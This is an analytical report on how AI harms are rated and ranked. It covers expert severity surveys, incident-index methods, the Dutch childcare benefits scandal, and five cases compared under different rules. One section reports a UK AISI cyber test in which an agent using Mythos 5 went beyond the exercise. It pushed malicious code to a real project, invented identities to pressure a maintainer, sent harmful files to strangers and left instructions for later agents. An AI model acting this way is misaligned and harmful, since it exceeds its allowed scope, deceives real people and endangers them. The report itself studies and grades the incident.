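They suggest three reasons why some risks fell further than others: experts may consider those risks easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or a high starting figure may leave more room to fall. The last reason doesn't explain competitive dynamics very well, because that risk started about five points below dangerous capabilities but fell by as many points, a reduction of 58 per cent compared with 44 per cent.

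The business-as-usual baseline also changes over time. California's reporting law took effect in January 2026, two months after the final round, and an expert could have treated it either as an existing practice or as a new measure. The experts answered about nine months before OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity.

### Severity and concern

All 272 experts were also asked to choose up to three risks that most concerned them over the same five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of experts, followed by centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1 per cent). Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth for concern but 20th for severity.

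Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts may worry more about prominent risks outside their own field, or they may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't fully capture. The second explanation fits overreliance well. One expert described overreliance as a gradual loss of human judgement that would be very hard to reverse, and none of the survey's ten categories measures lost judgement or emotional dependence. The tracker now includes psychological harm, which would cover part of this.

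The two rankings also come from different groups, because only the 111 experts with relevant knowledge rated the severity of overreliance. Comparing those experts' severity ratings with their own top concerns would show how much of the gap comes from asking a different question.

### Harm to AI systems

One of the 24 risks is the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer. The panel had no suitable category for it, because all ten describe harm to people, their property, their institutions or the environment. The survey instructions were to use the category for human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate", but many experts found this difficult.

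Some experts considered harm to the systems themselves, while others considered harm to people who wrongly believe that a machine is conscious. Saeri and colleagues left these results out of their main charts and warned that low ratings don't mean the experts thought the issue unimportant. The statement that all 24 risks have at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe therefore includes one that the scale was not designed to measure.

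Even a column for AI suffering would not fully solve the problem. One expert thought it more than 99.999 per cent likely that there was nothing to worry about, but saw a 0.0001 per cent chance of suffering many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming. On the five-level scale, that chance raises the average severity only from 1 to 1.000004. The top level has no upper limit, so an average of levels counts a million deaths the same as something a billion times worse.

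### Ranking harms by who suffers them

Some researchers have tried to rank harms without putting a number on each injury. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, instead ranked the groups of people affected. They used 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, and followed four steps:

1. Sort the annotations into nine kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and political.
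2. For each kind, calculate the share of annotations that concern each of nine groups.
3. Put the groups in order, from those whose harm is least serious to those whose harm is most serious.
4. Combine the shares and the order into a score between 0 and 1, called AIH.

The illustrative order, from rank 1 to rank 9, is artists, subjects, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, governments and the general public. A harm's score is its average rank minus a half, divided by the number of groups. If 40 per cent of a harm's annotations concern workers (rank 5) and 60 per cent concern the general public (rank 9), its average rank is 7.4 and its score is (7.4 − 0.5) / 9, or 0.77.

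Political and economic harm scored highest at 0.85, followed by physical harm and psychological harm at 0.73 each. Autonomy (0.53) and financial and business harm (0.51) scored lowest. Human rights and civil liberties had 40 annotations for vulnerable groups, the most for any single group, but scored only 0.67. Weighting by group therefore moved political harm up and human rights down compared with a simple count.

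The score does not depend on how badly anyone was hurt, so with this order, a minor inconvenience to the general public counts for more than a worker's death. Vei and colleagues stress that users can choose their own order, but their choice can change the scores substantially. Across all possible orders, the score for political and economic harm ranges from 0.13 to 0.86, while the score for financial and business harm ranges from 0.35 to 0.67.

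Vei and colleagues found that the ranking hardly changed when they swapped up to five random pairs of neighbouring groups, so small disagreements about the order of the groups don't matter much. This test doesn't cover larger disagreements, since moving the general public from the top to the bottom would take eight such swaps.

### Ranking harms by concentration

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, applied a related method to 1,498 incidents from MIT's tracker, using the ten original categories. The tracker gives three ratings for each category: one for direct harm, one for indirect harm and one for harm inferred from the description. Giudici and colleagues combined all three with a version of the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality:

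1. For each category, count the incidents at each of the five levels, separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm.
2. Divide each count by the average for its type of rating, so that all three types carry equal weight.
3. Measure how much the five levels differ from one another in their counts, and convert the result into an index.

The index is high when nearly all incidents are at one level and low when they are spread evenly across levels. Giudici and colleagues also calculated AIH scores, this time from the severity ratings instead of the groups affected. The table shows the scores for direct harm converted into average ratings.

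| Category | Average direct rating | Rank | Concentration index | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 1.65 | 1 | 0.359 | 10 |
| Civil rights | 1.40 | 2 | 0.370 | 9 |
| Privacy | 1.37 | 3 | 0.378 | 8 |
| Financial | 1.34 | 4 | 0.391 | 6 |
| Differential treatment | 1.33 | 5 | 0.387 | 7 |
| Democracy | 1.14 | 6 | 0.420 | 5 |
| Physical | 1.14 | 7 | 0.438 | 4 |
| Property | 1.06 | 8 | 0.450 | 3 |
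| Infrastructure | 1.01 | 9 | 0.459 | 2 |
| Environmental | 1.00 | 10 | 0.461 | 1 |

The two rankings are almost exact opposites. Environmental harm ranks first for concentration because nearly every incident has the same rating, negligible. If every incident had that rating, the index would be 0.462, barely above the actual figure. It would also be 0.462 if every incident were rated catastrophic, because the calculation ignores which level is worse.

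Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index does not by itself indicate greater severity, but suggest that the top categories may deserve closer attention when governments or companies set priorities. The index gives little support for that suggestion. Environmental harm may well deserve attention, as the Delphi panel thought, but the evidence would have to come from elsewhere. Only 24 of the 1,498 incidents belong to the tracker's socioeconomic and environmental domain, and the tracker misses diffuse harms such as damage from the electricity use of many data centres.

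The average ratings can also mislead, because "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. If 100 of the 1,498 incidents had each killed someone and the rest had caused no physical harm, the average physical rating would be 1.13, almost the same as the actual figure. The 100 fatal incidents alone would average at least 3.

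## The same AI incidents ranked under different rules

An average over 1,498 incidents hides how much a single incident's rating depends on the rule the assessor uses. Five cases make this easier to see:

- **Chatbots:** US conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2025. There were about 12 million, and chatbots responded badly in about 4 million of them.
- **Grok images:** the wave of sexualised images that Grok users made of people without their consent, at about 6,700 an hour at its peak.
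- **Driverless cars:** a year of Waymo's service at its pace in the spring of 2026. That is 204 million miles and, at Waymo's usual rate, about 137 crashes with injuries.
- **Dutch benefits:** a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, partly guided by a risk-scoring model, wrongly took childcare benefit from tens of thousands of parents.
- **UK test:** a government hacking exercise in July 2026 in which a model tried to plant malicious code in a real software project.

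### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly stopped or reclaimed childcare benefits and accused many parents of fraud. Families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

From 2013 the authority used a self-learning system that scored applications for risk and sent those with the highest scores to staff for checking. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the system used whether applicants had Dutch nationality as an indicator of risk. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff received no explanation for high scores.

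Officials, not the score, took money from families, under rules that could cost them a whole year's benefit for a small error. Officials also investigated some parents as a group because the parents used the same childcare agency, which required no score. The official figures include everyone the authority wronged and don't show how many the model had selected, so they are an upper limit on the number of parents harmed with the model's help.

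The Dutch finance ministry's progress report *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) shows how slowly the size of the harm emerged.

| December of | Parents registered | Full assessments finished | Recovery costs since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 49,491 | 5,333 | €1.4 billion |
| 2022 | 59,417 | 20,435 | €2.4 billion |
| 2023 | 68,376 | 34,911 | €3.9 billion |
| 2024 | 69,251 | 57,479 | €5.5 billion |
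| 2025 | 69,577 | 69,218 | €6.9 billion |

Not everyone who registered was a victim. The ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (October 2024) put the number of recognised parents at 37,700. That number rose to 40,342 by the end of 2024 and 43,753 by the end of 2025. The total budget up to 2028 was then €11.3 billion. By October 2026 it was heading towards €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The ministry still aims to finish in 2027, but Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that it will probably miss that date and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

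#### What the parents lost

The recovery has cost the state €6.9 billion, of which only about €1.7 billion is basic compensation to parents. The rest includes debt relief, payments to children, local support and an organisation with almost 1,900 full-time posts.

Even the €1.7 billion is an imperfect measure of loss. A recognised parent receives 25 per cent of the wrongly withheld or reclaimed amount for material damage, and €500 for every half-year the problem lasted. Suppose a parent lost €4,000 and waited 12 years for a decision. The formula adds €1,000 and €12,000 to the €4,000, for a total of €17,000, but the parent would receive €30,000 because that is the minimum for every recognised parent.

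Members of the lower house asked how often compensation exceeded the actual damage. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) gives no count of overpayments, but reports that about 60 per cent of recognised parents received the minimum and that the average was about €40,400. In July, the ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) acknowledged that press reports of possible overcompensation had raised justified questions. Compensation can also fall short of the loss. By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had claimed for additional damage, and the scheme had settled only 3,300 of those claims.

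The scheme sets a baseline for this additional damage. According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, if a parent repaid less than €2,000 a year for one or two years, the standard scheme does not presume any further damage, and the parent has to supply evidence of it. In effect, the ministry assumes that an ordinary family could have paid a bill of that size without further damage, which may be wrong for a family that was already in debt.

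### The UK test of July 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI agents could find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, left their internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

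In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent strangers files containing harmful code, and left instructions online that later agents found and used. One member of the public opened the code, but suspected what it was and used an isolated environment.

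AISI found no real-world harm but said that some actions had a "limited real-world effect". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) is slightly less reassuring and describes actions that "impacted real people and organizations". In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) repeated that nobody was harmed but called the episode "a serious incident". Under the OECD's definitions, however, a near miss is a hazard rather than an incident.

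### Seven rules applied to five cases

We assigned the grades below by applying the published rules; they are not ratings issued by the OECD, MIT or anyone else. Another assessor could reasonably change several of them.

| Rule | Chatbots | Grok images | Driverless cars | Dutch benefits | UK test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD grade | Serious incident | Incident or serious incident | Serious incident | Serious incident | Hazard or serious hazard |
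| MIT five-level scale | Substantial | Substantial | Minor; substantial if anyone died | Severe | Negligible |
| California's SB 53 | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Financial loss; share of population affected | Not known; not known | Not known; not known | Not known; not known | About €1.7 billion in compensation; 0.24% of residents | None reported; none reported |
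| Disaster database (EM-DAT) | No entry | No entry | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| Harm net of a baseline | Not known | Not known | 632 fewer injury crashes than human drivers | Not known | None reported |
| Harm per unit of exposure | Bad response in 1 in 3 relevant conversations | Not known | 0.67 injury crashes per million miles | Not known | No reported harm in 122 runs |

The OECD's grades barely separate the cases. Under Perset and colleagues' definition, a year of crashes or a decade of benefit decisions can count as one incident, and a single death or serious injury makes an incident serious. Grading the chatbot case as serious means assuming that a chatbot contributed to at least one suicide, which families have alleged but which is hard to prove. The Dutch case qualifies as a serious breach of rights. The national human rights institute has found racial discrimination in 28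 of the 31 parents' complaints it has ruled on. An assessor who treated the affected families as a community could even call the Dutch case a disaster, because the debts exceeded what many of them could cope with.

The Dutch case ranks first on the MIT scale because €1.7 billion, about $2 billion at $1.15 to the euro, is well inside the range for severe. The chatbots rate as substantial if they contributed to between one and 99 deaths. If more than one in 40,000 of the bad responses had led to a death, there would have been over 100 deaths and the rating would rise to severe. The Grok images rate as level 3, which is the rating Gomez and colleagues reached with the numerical descriptions.

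None of the cases qualifies under California's SB 53 or for the EM-DAT disaster database, so neither can be used to rank them. The Dutch model and Waymo's software are not frontier models under SB 53, and the law doesn't cover chatbot advice or sexualised images. The UK agent deceived people, but without an injury, the law covers only deception of the developer. EM-DAT records natural and technological disasters, and no ordinary car crash kills ten people or affects 100. The Dutch case is large enough for both, with more than $1 billion lost and far more than 100 people affected, but withheld benefits are not property damage, and thousands of decisions over many years are hard to call a single incident.

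The row on financial loss uses the Cyber Monitoring Centre's approach but counts people instead of organisations. The Dutch case would then be Category 3, because the compensation is worth about £1.5 billion and the recognised parents are more than 0.1 per cent of the Netherlands' 18 million people. The Grok images cannot be categorised this way because neither the number of victims nor their losses are known.

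The last row can't produce a ranking either, because its units differ between conversations, miles and test runs. For the Dutch case, the natural unit would be families who claimed the benefit. About 720,000 received it in 2025, so the recognised victims equal 6 per cent of one year's claimants. The true share is probably lower, because many more families claimed at some point during the scandal.

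The UK figure of zero harms in 122 runs would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.5 per cent if the runs had been independent. They were not, because some agents reused accounts and files left by earlier ones. An assessor who counted dangerous conduct instead of harm would get a different result, because Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35.

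### Changing the counterfactual

Ranked by absolute harm, the driverless cars are above the UK test, because they had 137 injury crashes and the test had none. Human drivers would have had 769 over the same distance, so the cars' net harm is −632, which ranks them below the test. They would also rank below it against a much stricter baseline. If attentive drivers had half the average crash rate, the cars would still have prevented about 248 injury crashes.

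The severity of the Grok case depends more on the type of baseline. Suppose a skilled person with ordinary editing software needs half an hour to make one convincing image. Matching Grok's peak rate would have taken 3,350 people working without a break, so nearly all the images count as added harm against a pre-AI baseline. Against a post-AI baseline that includes an equally permissive rival, the added harm could be close to nothing. The Grok case would then drop from the chatbots' rank to the UK test's, although the people in the images would be no better off.

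The share of the harm in the Dutch case that would have occurred without the model is unknown. If the model selected a fifth of the recognised parents, and officials would have picked half of those anyway, the model would account for a tenth of the harm, or about $200 million of the compensation. That would still be severe on the MIT scale. The rating would fall to substantial, the same as the chatbots, only if the model's share were below about a twentieth. The very large uncertainty about the model's role therefore affects this rating less than one might expect, though it matters a great deal for judging whether banning such models would have prevented the scandal.

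The chatbots could move furthest in the ranking, but nobody knows whether they would move up or down. They responded better than the chatbots of 2024, but they may have led to more or fewer suicide attempts than there would have been without chatbots.

### Changing whose losses count

A US regulator that counted only American residents would rank the chatbots first and the Dutch case, which is first on the MIT scale, last or nearly last. A Dutch regulator would do almost the reverse, because the chatbot estimate covers only US users. National counts can also be hard to define, because some victims move abroad. By the end of 2025, 1,656 families in 45 countries had registered for the Dutch scheme's support for victims abroad. A count of current residents would leave them out, although the authority had harmed them as Dutch claimants.

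Including relatives can also change the order. At the peak rate, Grok would produce 160,800 images in a day. If each showed a different person, that day would have more victims than the 43,753 parents in the Dutch case. But the Dutch ministry also knows of 122,715 children who qualify for help, and counting them raises the Dutch total to 166,468, just above the Grok figure. The Grok figure is probably much too high as a count of victims for that day, since users probably made many images of the same people, but it also covers only one day.

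Counting the children and leaving them out can both be defended. A court measuring the debt would count only the parents, because they received the repayment demands, but a council planning support would also have to count the children, some of whom are now adults with problems of their own. The scheme gives children up to €10,000 each, which at least treats them as victims in their own right.

### The first week and the tenth year

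No first-week count of the Dutch victims exists. The closest substitute is a group of 232 families who used a particular childcare agency. The tax authority stopped their payments in 2014, and three years later the national ombudsman described their treatment as disproportionately harsh. Suppose, generously, that an assessor had found all 232 families in the first week and had known what compensation they would eventually need.

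| | First week | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Victims identified | At most 232 families | 37,700 parents |
| Compensation at the later average of €40,400 | €9.4 million | €1.5 billion |
| MIT financial rating | Substantial | Severe |

The early count would have included 0.6 per cent of the parents recognised by 2024. On the MIT scale, the Dutch case would have tied with the chatbots and the Grok images, and it ranks above them only over the longer horizon. In practice, the first-week rating would have been even lower, because a parent who loses a benefit looks like a suspected cheat until someone checks the decision. The OECD's monitor, with its window of a few days, would have had little chance of capturing the scale of the harm.

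Much of the growth since 2020 reflects recognition of old harm, not new injuries. Even so, the Dutch experience suggests that a careful investigator could not have found the true number at once. The people who carried out the scheme's first check were looking for victims, yet they missed 14,805 parents who were recognised after the full assessment, about a third of the total. Another 92 were recognised only after a formal objection.

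Over an even longer horizon, an assessor could count the whole recovery budget of €11.3 billion as the scandal's financial loss. That is about $13 billion, which falls in the gap between severe and catastrophic on the MIT scale. It is the largest figure for the Dutch case and the only one that has no grade on the scale. An assessor would have good reason to reject it anyway, because it includes the administrative cost of the recovery.

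Using a longer time horizon has so far made no difference for the UK test. The actions took place over four days, and AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering them. It also worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind. The count could still rise because AISI is checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

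### The price of a death

Several of the rules treat a number of deaths and a sum of money as equally serious. Dividing the money by the number of deaths gives an implied price per death. For OpenAI, the table again uses 2,000 people and $200 billion.

| Threshold | Money | People | Implied price per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, severe harm | $200 billion | 2,000 | $100 million |
| California and New York | $1 billion | 50 | $20 million |
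| MIT scale, severe | $100 million | 100 | $1 million |
| MIT scale, catastrophic | $100 billion | 1 million | $100,000 |

The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $13.2 million for 2023. It uses this figure to weigh the cost of safety rules against the deaths they prevent. California's implied price is about one and a half times that figure, OpenAI's is more than seven times, and the price at the top of the MIT scale is less than a hundredth of it.

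The MIT scale is also internally inconsistent. It equates a death with $1 million at the severe level but $100,000 at the catastrophic level. The catastrophic financial threshold would have to be $1 trillion to keep the value at $1 million per death. The $10 billion threshold that Saeri and colleagues first tried would have implied only $10,000 per death.

The price put on a death can decide which of two cases ranks higher. The roughly $2 billion paid to Dutch parents equals 20 deaths at OpenAI's implied price, 100 at California's, about 150 at the official US value and 20,000 at the top MIT price. If chatbots contributed to 500 deaths in a year, those deaths would rank above the Dutch scandal at the first three prices and far below it at the fourth.

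None of these bodies published its threshold as an exchange rate, though, so the figures aren't very reliable. A threshold marks the point at which a company must report or a developer must act, and the body that set it may simply have picked two round numbers that both seemed alarming. OpenAI's wording is especially imprecise. If "thousands" meant 9,000 people, the price would fall from $100 million to $22 million.

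California, New York and OpenAI count serious injuries as well as deaths. If 45 of California's 50 casualties survived and their injuries were given no weight, $1 billion would correspond to five deaths at $200 million each. California also counts only property damage, while the MIT scale counts any financial loss, including lost wages.

The official value describes how people trade money against small risks to themselves. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death. That figure is a reasonable guide to whether a crash barrier is worth building, but it doesn't show that losing $13.2 million is as bad as killing someone.
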